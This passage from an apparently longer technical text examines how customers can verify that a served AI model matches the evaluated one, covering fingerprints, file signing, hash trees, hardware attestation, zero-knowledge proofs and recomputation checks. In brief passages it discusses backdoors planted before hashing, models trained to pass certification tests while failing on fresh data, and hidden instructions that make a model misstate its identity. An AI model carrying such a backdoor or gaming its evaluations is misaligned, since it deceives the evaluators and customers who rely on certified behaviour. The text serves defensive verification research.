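Even the dated names, which OpenAI documents as fixed snapshots, returned dozens of values. An evaluator might record the value during a test, and a customer might record it again some weeks later. If each reading is like a random draw from the two-month record, the chance that the two match is the sum of the squares of all the values' shares, which can't exceed the share of the most common value. At least 81 percent of such comparisons would therefore show a mismatch for the steadiest name, and at least 92 percent for gpt-4.1.

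A certificate that fails this often is useless, but the failures do not show that OpenAI changed any weights. The value may also depend on the serving software, the hardware, and other settings between the customer and the model, and OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into it. If a provider ran one checkpoint on 37 groups of machines with slightly different software and gave each group its own value, customers would see 37 values for the same weights.

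A hash of only a layout's shapes stays the same when irrelevant parts of the file change, such as the date. OpenAI could likewise publish separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the software, so a customer could see which had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is stable enough to serve as a reference, but their data support a narrower conclusion about the field itself. They define a name as unstable only when it reaches materially different configurations, and they did not test whether answers with different fingerprints differed materially.

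The values do seem to contain some information about the model. Of the 145 values that appeared under either the alias gpt-4o or the August 2024 snapshot, 121 appeared under both. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which lists that snapshot as the alias's target. The snapshots from May and November 2024 shared no values with any other name. A customer might therefore use the field to work out which snapshot an alias points to, but not to confirm that the snapshot has stayed the same.

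Customers now have less chance to do even that. OpenAI has deprecated the field, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

### Version hashes at Replicate

A company can attach a much better identifier to a model it serves, as Replicate does with its version hashes. Replicate also keeps older versions available under their hashes, so a published result can stay usable after an update. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies they studied.

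Together AI is a smaller example, the only one of the seven hosts that publishes each model's numerical format. Abraham and Bucknall cite these two cases to argue that other companies omit such details by choice, not because of a technical barrier. The argument is convincing for a model's weights, because a company could publish a hash of a secret model's weights without revealing them. It is less convincing for the whole served system. A provider may update its misuse filters every few days, and a single hash of everything would change each time, as OpenAI's fingerprint did. Separate hashes for the weights and the filters would avoid this. Customers would still have to trust the provider to report each hash accurately, though attestation could reduce that dependence.

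## Signing a checkpoint and attesting the server that loads it

Replicate labels each model version with a hash, but customers have to trust that its servers run that version. A stricter certificate would require less trust. An evaluator would hash the checkpoint and sign a statement containing the hash, the results and the configuration used. The provider would then load the weights on a machine whose hardware reports what it is running, and the customer's software would check that report before sending a question.

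Companies already offer tools for most of these steps. The companies are mostly describing their own products, so their accounts are better evidence of how the tools are meant to work than of how well they resist attack.

### Signing the files

A large checkpoint usually consists of many files, including the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. Someone could alter the tokenizer without changing the weights, so a useful signature has to cover every file. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, has a standard for this. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any size and format. The project's leaders work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

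A signing tool hashes every file in the checkpoint and lists the hashes in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest and publishes the signature separately, so the model files don't change. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its online catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, but a user who wants proof has to download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate and run the check. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but checking the signature is a separate step. Checksums catch a damaged download, but they would not catch an attacker who replaced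 both the files and the checksums.

Developers also have to keep their signing keys secret, sometimes for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them sign with an online login instead. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the service records these signatures in a public log. Customers then have to trust the service too. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token gain permanent access.

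A developer with trustworthy training infrastructure can still train and sign a model that gives dangerous advice. Google (2025) therefore overstated the case when it wrote that, with such infrastructure, signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model".

### Adding the evaluation to the signature

OpenSSF's format lets a signer include details such as the model's version or training settings, but doesn't require them. To certify an evaluation, an evaluator would have to sign a more specific statement, such as that the checkpoint with a given hash scored 71 percent on version 2 of a benchmark, using 16-bit weights and a system prompt with a given hash.

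Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose attaching signed claims to a model's hash in this way, including summaries of evaluations. Because each claim contains the hash, nobody can reuse it for another model. Software at the entrance to a company's systems would read the claims, then allow, block or quarantine the model. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no identified signer and is in a format that can run hidden code while loading. The software quarantines it and records what is missing. Efabless enforced a similar rule when it began building chips only from commits that had passed the precheck. The four-page position paper plans experiments but reports none, and the evaluations it mentions are basic, such as checking that a new version has not broken something.

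*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and the deployment to each answer. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the weights that produced it. The document was one company's draft for the body that sets internet standards, and it expired in October 2026.

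Sharif's chain has no record for an evaluation. Adding one would be easy, but it would matter who signed it. If the provider signs its own scores, it can't later deny having published them, but customers still have to trust the provider that the scores are right. An outside evaluator's signature would be more like a foundry's approval of a waiver, because it would come from a separate organization.

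In the last record of the chain, the provider signs each answer together with the hash of the weights that supposedly produced it. If ordinary software on the provider's server holds the signing key, that software can attach the approved hash to an answer from a cheaper model and sign both. The signature would help a customer prove in court that the provider had made a false statement, but the customer would first have to discover that it was false.

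### A hash tree for 140 gigabytes

A server reads a large checkpoint from disk piece by piece. If software checked the whole file before the server read it, someone who controlled the disk could change the contents between the check and the read. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, gives this as its reason for not relying on a signature check alone. Its free tool, Modelwrap, uses a hash tree (Merkle tree) to let the server check each piece as it reads it.

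Suppose a file has four blocks, A, B, C and D. Software hashes each block, then hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results together to get the root hash. To check block C later, a computer needs only the root, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. It hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the outcome with the root. If anyone has changed C, the two will differ. The check needs two hashes besides the root for four blocks, and one more each time the file doubles in size.

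A 140-gigabyte checkpoint divided into blocks of 4,096 bytes has 140,000,000,000/4,096, or about 34.2 million, blocks. A binary hash tree with 25 levels can hold only 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, so this one needs 26. A computer can therefore check any block with 26 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 832 bytes in total.

Tinfoil's real tree is flatter because it combines 128 hashes at a time instead of two. Three levels would cover only 128³, or about 2.1 million blocks, but four cover 268 million, which is enough for this checkpoint. The lowest level of hashes takes up 1/128 of the checkpoint's size, the next level 1/128 of that, and so on. Together the levels take up 1/127 of the checkpoint's size, or about 1.1 gigabytes. That is about 0.8 percent, which matches what Tinfoil measured.

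Comparing two hash trees also shows which blocks differ, much as XYALIS's window hashes do for chip layouts. This would help an engineer find a damaged part of a file, but it would be less informative after further training, which can change weights in nearly every block.

### Loading the weights in protected hardware

A hash tree protects customers only if the server uses the right root hash and can't skip the check. Tinfoil therefore runs its models in enclaves. An enclave is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the machine operator's. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software in it and signs a report of the hash, called an attestation. The weights load from disk afterward, so an ordinary attestation doesn't cover them.

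Modelwrap puts the root hash in the startup instructions for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the processor includes these instructions in its report. The kernel also contains dm-verity, a part of Linux that checks every disk read against a hash tree. When the serving software reads a block of weights, dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the hashes don't match, the read fails with an error. The report can therefore show, before any weights have loaded, that the machine will load only weights that match the root hash from that disk. Android phones have protected their system files in the same way since 2013.

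In Tinfoil's tests, checking every block made loading from a fast disk take about 80 percent longer. The delay comes mainly when the server starts, because once the weights are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), the server no longer reads them from disk and the model runs at full speed. Preparing the disk image and hash tree for the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes 25 seconds, a step needed only once for each version.

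For an open-weight model, anyone can download the published files, run Modelwrap, and compare the root hash with the one in the server's report. Customers of a secret model can confirm only that the root hash has stayed the same. They would learn more if an evaluator had put that root hash in a signed statement. Better still, the evaluator could run the tests on the attested server and keep the server's report with the results. The report would then identify both the weights and the serving software used in the evaluation.

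### What the customer's software checks

Cohere, one of the nine companies on the Silent Updates Scorecard, offers an encrypted service whose customers check attestations automatically. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes how a program on the customer's side asks the server for an encryption key and evidence about its hardware and software. The program confirms that the evidence is genuine, relying on AMD or Intel for the main processor and NVIDIA for the GPU, and checks that the measured software matches an approved list.

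The program also confirms that the encryption key belongs to the attested machine. Otherwise, a provider could show a genuine report from one machine and have a different machine answer the question. To rule out old reports, the program sends a random number that AMD-based machines must include in their evidence. On Intel-based machines, it accepts only a token that expires within minutes. If any check fails, the program sends nothing further.

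Cohere's web page shows customers a green shield for each attested model, but the company warns them not to treat the shield as proof because it isn't linked to their own connection. NVIDIA's "Signed" badge has the same limitation.

For its AMD-based machines, Cohere publishes the approved measurements in signed releases and records them in Sigstore's public log. This is close to a machine-readable list of authorized configurations. A person still has to make some decisions, such as when an Intel processor's firmware is out of date. The customer then sees a warning and has to judge whether the known security problems matter, much as a foundry judges a waiver request.

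Cohere describes measurements of the firmware, operating system, serving software and GPU, but does not list the weights as a separate item. To match the service to a published evaluation, a customer would also need to know whether the measured files include the weights and what hash the evaluator recorded for them.

### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation covers only what the machine measured, and a provider can change answers in parts of the system that weren't measured. For example, a chatbot's web server could add a long system prompt to each question before passing it to an enclave, and the enclave's report would be the same whatever the prompt contained. The web server could also send half the questions to a cheaper model instead of the enclave.

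If the customer's computer encrypts the question so that only the attested machine can decrypt it, servers along the way can't read or rewrite it. Any system prompt then has to come from the customer's own software or from inside the attested machine. According to Tinfoil, the server that routes requests to its models also runs in an enclave with its own report. Tinfoil's machine checks its configuration file against an attested hash during startup, so a provider could put a system prompt in that file and have the report cover it. A misuse filter that downloads new rules every hour is harder to cover. Like the weights, the rules arrive after startup, but the report can't include their hash in advance because they haven't been written yet. The enclave could instead accept only rules signed by the provider and log them.

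Someone also has to read the attested software. The attestation report identifies a program by its hash, which doesn't show whether the program sends difficult questions to a second model. Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for code that does this.

The customer still has to trust the hardware makers to protect their signing keys and isolate enclaves correctly. Researchers have repeatedly found attacks on protected hardware, some of which require physical access to the machine. A provider usually has that access or rents from a company that does. The processor is also a manufactured chip, and Dorschel and colleagues showed that an attacker can alter a chip in ways that do not appear in microscope images.

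### Choosing signatures that may have to be replaced

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public, nor do they affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

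Some tools for certifying models still use older signature methods. Sharif's draft specifies ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method, and acknowledges that a quantum computer could break it. The Intel token that Cohere's customers check has an RSA signature. The joint statement does not show whether either method has the new weaknesses, so evaluators who use them now should be ready to re-sign their statements with a different method.

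Sharif's planned replacement is ML-DSA, a NIST standard based on mathematical structures called lattices. But in late November, Anthropic published a new way to attack some lattice problems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-DSA over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though the attack affected no system in use.

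None of this is a reason to stay with the older methods. Ryan (2026) explains that the November results do not break lattice-based cryptography in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, and a group of cryptographers agrees in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack would need a large quantum computer to work against the NIST standards, and far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace.

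An evaluator could follow this advice by signing each statement twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies on hash functions instead of lattices. Customers would accept a statement only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both schemes. The second signature would add kilobytes, which is negligible next to a 140-gigabyte checkpoint.

Attestations are harder to update because the hardware makers choose how their processors sign them. A provider may have to wait for new firmware or buy new machines. Otto reports that the US National Security Agency's advice of 2 December includes identifying which equipment organizations cannot patch.

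### Proving a score without revealing the weights

Attestation makes customers depend on hardware makers. Another approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For example, it could show that the model with a certain hash scored 92 percent on a certain test while keeping the model's weights secret.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes an early system that works for many kinds of model. The system converts a model's calculation into a long list of arithmetic conditions. For each test question, the developer produces a proof that weights with the published hash satisfy every condition for that input and output. A customer can later request the same kind of proof for an answer from the live service. If that proof contains the same hash, the answer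 came from the evaluated weights.

Checking a proof is quick, but making one can be very slow.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of the key needed to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Small sequence model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (VAE decoder) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
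| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

The language model took longer than the image generator, despite having fewer parameters, because it does more arithmetic for each output. It also needs a separate proof for every token, so proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would take 77 hours, although several machines could share the work. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models Tinfoil timed, has about 480,000 times as many parameters as this nanoGPT. South and colleagues said in 2024 that such computational demands kept their system from being used on the largest models.

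To reduce the work, they suggest that a provider answer immediately and prove the answer later, or prove only the answers that customers challenge. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10 percent of its answers. If customers challenge 30 answers at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If the provider substitutes only 1 percent of answers, the chance falls to 26 percent. The provider must not be able to predict which answers customers will challenge.

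A valid proof can still certify a bad model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed this for a provider that knows the test data before it finishes training. In one experiment, a model certified as more than 99 percent accurate scored less than 30 percent on fresh samples from the same source. The cryptography worked as intended, but the proof covered only the score on one set of test data, so the problem would remain even if customers were using exactly the model that passed.

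Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three did not resist this kind of cheating. The descriptions of the other three left out important details but suggested using public test data, which would make them vulnerable too.

Their remedy is for the provider to commit to a model first, for example by publishing its hash, and for the auditor to draw test data only afterwards, independently of the model and its training. A model that is right 30 percent of the time has about six chances in a million of answering all ten of ten fresh questions correctly. Auditors would need new questions for each model, since a provider can learn the old ones during an audit.

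A signed evaluation report needs the same precaution, whether or not it uses a zero-knowledge proof. The certificate should record when the developer fixed the weights and when the evaluator chose the questions.

Chip designers have the foundry's rule deck before they start drawing. This does no harm because DRC measures all the shapes its rules cover, so a designer can pass only by making the whole layout follow those rules. An AI evaluation covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows which ones can train the model to do well on those alone.

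### The missing schematic

LVS avoids the problem of untested inputs by comparing a circuit's connections. The NAND gate described earlier, whose lower n-type transistor is wrongly connected to B instead of A, fails only when A is 0 and B is 1. An engineer who tried the other three inputs would conclude that it worked. LVS finds the wrong connection without running the circuit.

To do the same for an AI model, software would need a reference to compare the weights against, but nobody decides in advance what the weights should be. A second training run from a different random start can produce quite different weights that work just as well.

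A hash or an attestation compares the weights only with an earlier copy. If someone plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare phrase triggers, before the evaluator hashes the checkpoint, the signature, the hash tree and the attestation will all be valid, and the customer will receive the backdoored model. Tan and colleagues warn that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

The training recipe could serve as a kind of reference. If a developer recorded its code, data and random choices precisely enough, an auditor could repeat the training and compare the hashes, or check a proof that the developer had followed the recipe. Either check would reveal weights edited after training. But nobody can read a huge collection of training text and work out how the resulting model will behave, as an engineer can with the schematic of a NAND gate. The misleading models that Luck and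 colleagues made could pass such a check, because the researchers used ordinary training methods and manipulated only the data.

Someone who favours the chip comparison might reply that a behaviour specification, a developer's public document on how its model should act, takes the place of the schematic. The developer can number each version. Like the specification, a schematic only states what its designers want, and LVS doesn't require an exact match either.

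A specification states what the developer intends, but it is difficult to compare with the weights. LVS extracts a netlist from a layout by fixed rules. Nobody has such rules for a model's behaviour, so evaluators have to ask questions and judge the answers. If a specification lets a model explain how locks work but not help a burglar, two careful judges may disagree about whether it allows an answer on opening a neighbour's door.

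Evaluators also can't test every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, far more than the roughly 2×10¹⁹ inputs of the 32-bit multiplier, which are already too many for engineers to simulate.

A certificate should still name the version of the specification the evaluator used, so that readers can tell if the developer later changes what it expects of the model. Software can enforce some requirements completely. For example, attested code can check that each answer is under a length limit or follows a required data format before the server sends it. It is much harder to write a rule like that for judging whether medical advice is safe.

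## Which differences in serving still count as the same model

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported unusually poor answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the reports to three separate faults in the systems that serve the models.

On 5 August, Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers set up for a forthcoming one-million-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and 16 percent were misrouted in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was rarer on other companies' services, peaking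 at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and affecting less than 0.0004 percent on Google's. A user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again with the next message.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

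The remaining fault came from new code for choosing each token. Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable one. An older workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the cause. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company gives no percentages for the two TPU faults.

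Anthropic took weeks to diagnose these faults. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved faults on 9 September, and its postmortem eight days later described three. Whether the compiler bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The decline in quality did not show up in Anthropic's benchmarks, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

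A hash of the weights would not have caught the TPU faults, because the errors arose in the software that turned the weights' results into tokens. A hash could have revealed the misrouting only if the long-context servers held different weights and the machine that answered reported the hash of the weights it was using. The approved checkpoint's hash would have been correct either way. Attestation of the serving software might not have caught the compiler bug either, since Anthropic had deployed the new code on purpose and would presumably have approved it.

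To repair the fault, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It warned that this could slightly alter which tokens the model considers, and that some customers might want to adjust their settings. A rule that the same model must always give identical answers would have flagged the repair as well as the fault, so a useful certificate has to allow some differences and reject others.

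### The evaluated checkpoint as the schematic

A model's weights have no schematic, but the checkpoint that the evaluators tested can serve as a reference for the build that the provider runs. The comparison with LVS is strongest when the evaluated checkpoint stands in for the schematic and the served build for the layout. The comparison holds even if the checkpoint is a bad model, because LVS also treats its reference as correct.

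The evaluated checkpoint and the deployed model can differ a good deal as files. To run a checkpoint efficiently, a provider may reorder its weights, divide them among many chips, round them, and compile the calculation for particular hardware. LVS-style software would have to ignore the conversions that leave the model the same and report the others.

A very small network shows how far this can go. It takes one number, x, and computes

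f(x) = 0.37 max(0, x) + 0.81 max(0, −x)

where max(0, x) means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden units. One multiplies the input by 1 and contributes to the output with a weight of 0.37. The other multiplies the input by −1 and contributes with a weight of 0.81. The table compares this network with a version that stores the units in the opposite order and a version that rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25.

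| Version | First unit's weights (in, out) | Second unit's weights (in, out) | f(1) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated | 1, 0.37 | −1, 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Units swapped | −1, 0.81 | 1, 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Weights rounded | 1, 0.25 | −1, 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Swapping the units changes the file and its hash, but f(x) stays the same for every x. This resembles a permitted netlist reduction, such as treating the inputs of a NAND gate as interchangeable. A general rule guarantees the function is the same, so software can check the swap without running the network. For example, it could sort the units by their weights before computing a hash, so that both versions have the same hash. This matters more in larger networks, since a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which compute the same function.

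Rounding is different because it changes the function. The output for x = 1 falls by about a third, and the error grows with the input, reaching 1.2 when x is 10. Suppose a service refuses any request for which f(x) is above 0.3. With the evaluated network, it refuses positive inputs above about 0.81, but with the rounded one it refuses only those above 1.2, so the rounding lets through every input between those values. The rounded file also doesn't identify the original network, since any output weight between 0.125 and 0.375 rounds to 0.25.

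LVS also allows tolerances, for instance on the width of a transistor, but engineers can calculate how a slightly narrower transistor will affect the current. Nobody can yet work out from billions of small changes to a model's weights which answers will be different, so a tolerance on the weights doesn't set a known limit on the change in behaviour.

Software can still check that a provider carried out the rounding as claimed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of the inputs used, including a hash of the original weights. An auditor could then repeat the conversion and compare the results. One release of the conversion software could store blocks of zeros differently on different processors, so the manifest must also record the processor type unless the software writes such blocks in one standard form.

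This is probably the closest AI equivalent of LVS, since it ties the served file to the evaluated one through a stated set of permitted changes. But it would also pass the rounded network in the table. Applying the same recipe again would give 0.25 and 0.75, and f(1) would still be wrong by a third. The check shows where the quantized weights came from, but evaluators would have to rerun their tests to learn how the quantized model behaves.

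*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a tool that treats the two kinds of change separately. It runs each part of a model twice on a fixed input, once in its ordinary form and once converted to use whole numbers. Steps that only rearrange numbers must match bit for bit, while steps that involve rounding must agree within a bound. For a whole model, the tool reports how closely the two versions agree, such as how often they rank the same token highest, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

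### Why honest machines disagree

Even without quantization, two honest servers with the same weights can give different answers. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting with 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

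Different chips add numbers in different orders, and so can a single chip when it handles more requests at once. This changes the results slightly. When two tokens have almost the same score, that small change can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always chose its top-scoring token.

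*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a similar result for weights that had passed a fingerprint check. Software prepared the same model ten times, and the recorded parts of its fingerprints matched every time. Yet four of 20 repeat runs on the same input gave different tokens.

Serving software can also have much larger effects than rounding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who ran one model with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware on five serving programs. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points, and the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safety training varied by 8.9 points on identical weights. Some of this variation came from numerical differences and some from default settings that a user could correct. The survey also examined papers that ran language models locally. Of those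 that released no code, only about 36 percent named the serving program, so readers of the rest can't tell which program produced the scores.

A single setting can matter even more. In one of the book's own experiments, a model answered 93.18 percent of the mathematics problems correctly when it could write up to 1,024 tokens, and 0.08 percent when it was limited to eight. The weights were the same, but the shorter limit cut off almost every response before the answer.

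### Recomputing answers within a tolerance

An auditor who has the weights can rerun the calculation on a trusted computer. Results differ slightly even between machines that run the model as claimed, so the auditor needs a way to tell rounding differences from a real change. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR to do this.

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Common serving software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can generate the same ones. The auditor then runs the provider's finished answer through the trusted copy of the model to see which token it would have chosen at each step.

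Suppose the trusted copy gives "cat" a score of 5.00 and "dog" 4.80, and the seed adds 0.10 to "cat" and 0.32 to "dog". The totals are 5.10 and 5.12, so the trusted copy picks "dog". If the provider's answer has "cat" at that position, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "tree", whose total is 2.10, the gap is 3.02, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

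Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When both sides used an honest configuration, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method could detect weights quantized to four bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Here it covers only detection thresholds with at most 1 percent false alarms.) Quantizing only the model's short-term memory of the conversation to eight bits was harder to detect, requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Slightly altered models still produce the expected token more than 95 percent of the time, so the auditor needs a lot of text to find the exceptions.

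They also imitated a sampling bug a little like Anthropic's. For 1 percent of tokens, the software chose at random from the two most likely tokens, or from the top 32, regardless of the model's scores. The method caught both versions in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In the largest model, with several types of hardware in the honest group, the simple average missed the two-token version, but a calculation that gave more weight to rare large gaps caught it.

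Deciding which runs belong in the honest group was partly a matter of judgement. For the largest model, one widely used serving program differed from the others about as much as the eight-bit memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest group because including it would have made the tolerance too wide to catch the eight-bit memory, even though a provider using that program would have had the right weights and settings. They acknowledge that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable. A foundry makes a similar decision when it grants a waiver.

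A wide tolerance also gives a dishonest provider room to cheat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that rounding errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, grew with longer chains of calculation and were too large for recomputation to give a meaningful guarantee. It also showed how an attacker could exploit this. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) got better results by checking one part of the model at a time inside protected hardware. It set the tolerance at twice the largest error in honest runs, and caught every planted error without rejecting any honest run. The planted errors don't show what an attacker who knew the tolerance could do by staying just below it.

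Other evidence suggests that a tolerance can hide even large errors if the checks don't examine the right step. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) tried a set of checks on 8,232 combinations of planted faults and conditions. Four of the five kinds of fault in the last stage of the calculation, 4,704 combinations in all, got past every check, in some cases even when every output number was wrong. The results still matched the test plan, with no misses or false alarms counted, because the plan had not expected the checks to find those faults.

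Whole-number arithmetic would remove the need for a tolerance between machines, because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains the benefit for a common hardware check. If a computer multiplies 2 by 3 and by 5, the results should add up to 2 × 8, or 16. Any difference is an error when the arithmetic uses whole numbers, but rounded decimals can produce a slight difference even on a healthy machine, so the engineer has to choose how much to allow.

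Converting a model to whole numbers is a form of quantization, so the converted model won't behave exactly like the original. But evaluators could test the converted version, and every machine that served it correctly would give exactly the same results. The provider would make the approximation once, before the evaluation, and later checks could require an exact match.

All these methods need the weights or the provider's cooperation. A customer can check an open-weight model on a rented computer, and this would be worthwhile because hosts' versions of the same model can behave differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' use of tools was only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version's. For closed models, the provider could run the check on its own traffic. *IMMACULATE* (2026) runs its full-precision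 reference inside protected hardware, which might let a provider prove the result to outsiders without giving them the weights.

Customers also need the provider to use a known seed, unless they ask it to turn randomness off. Turning randomness off makes a check possible today, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model only for those requests.

### Testing from the answers alone

Most customers have neither the weights nor the seeds, but they can collect many answers and test whether the answers look like the claimed model's. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several ways of doing this.

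One approach was to train a text classifier to recognize a model's style. Earlier work had found that such classifiers could tell different model families apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80 percent of the time. Cai and colleagues tested whether they could tell each of four models from its eight-bit version, with 10,000 training samples for each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.65 percent, no better than chance. Asking a model what it was didn't help either, because it might name its family and developer but seldom gave its size or numerical format correctly. A hidden instruction could also often make it claim to be another company's model.

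A more sensitive method, called model equality testing, compares two collections of answers to the same prompts. It counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the service resemble each other more than they resemble answers from a trusted copy, the service may be running something else. To judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, the auditor mixes the two collections, splits them at random into two new groups, and repeats the calculation many times.

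For smaller models, this test detected eight-bit weights less than 20 percent of the time. The rate was usually about 5 percent, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider. Cai and colleagues had better results with a larger model, but detection became harder when the provider mixed in answers from the real model.

Customers are unlikely to suffer much from eight-bit weights on the kinds of prompts tested, since thousands of samples don't reveal the difference. But a quantized model could write ordinary conversation in the same style and still answer a few dangerous questions differently.

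These tests also assume that the provider and the auditor use the same settings. If providers can choose their own settings, an honest provider can look more suspicious than a dishonest one.

### CertClaim's list of authorized configurations

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the AI company StepFun studied this problem for coding agents, AI systems that read, edit and run code for a user. The company behind such a service may add its own system prompt, change the sampling settings, or turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and customers generally can't see which it has done. The researchers used six existing methods to audit honest services running the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. Each method wrongly rejected some of these services, and three rejected every service that had turned reasoning off.

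CertClaim makes the permitted settings part of the claim. Instead of claiming to serve "Qwen3.5-27B", a provider claims to serve it in one of a fixed list of configurations. Lu and colleagues authorized nine for this model:

- the default settings
- a preset with reasoning on
- two presets with reasoning off
- a general system prompt
- a system prompt that gives the model a role
- conversion to eight bits by the serving software
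- the official eight-bit checkpoint
- added notes about the user's project

The auditor first runs coding tasks on the real model in each configuration. The tasks come in pairs that differ in one respect, so one version may ask the agent to check its work, or include a test that contradicts the instructions. Software then records behavior such as how often the agent tests its code, how many calls it makes to the model, and how much it writes. For open-weight models, the auditor also sends at least 400 ordinary prompts and compares each answer with 50 generated from the public weights in the same configuration.

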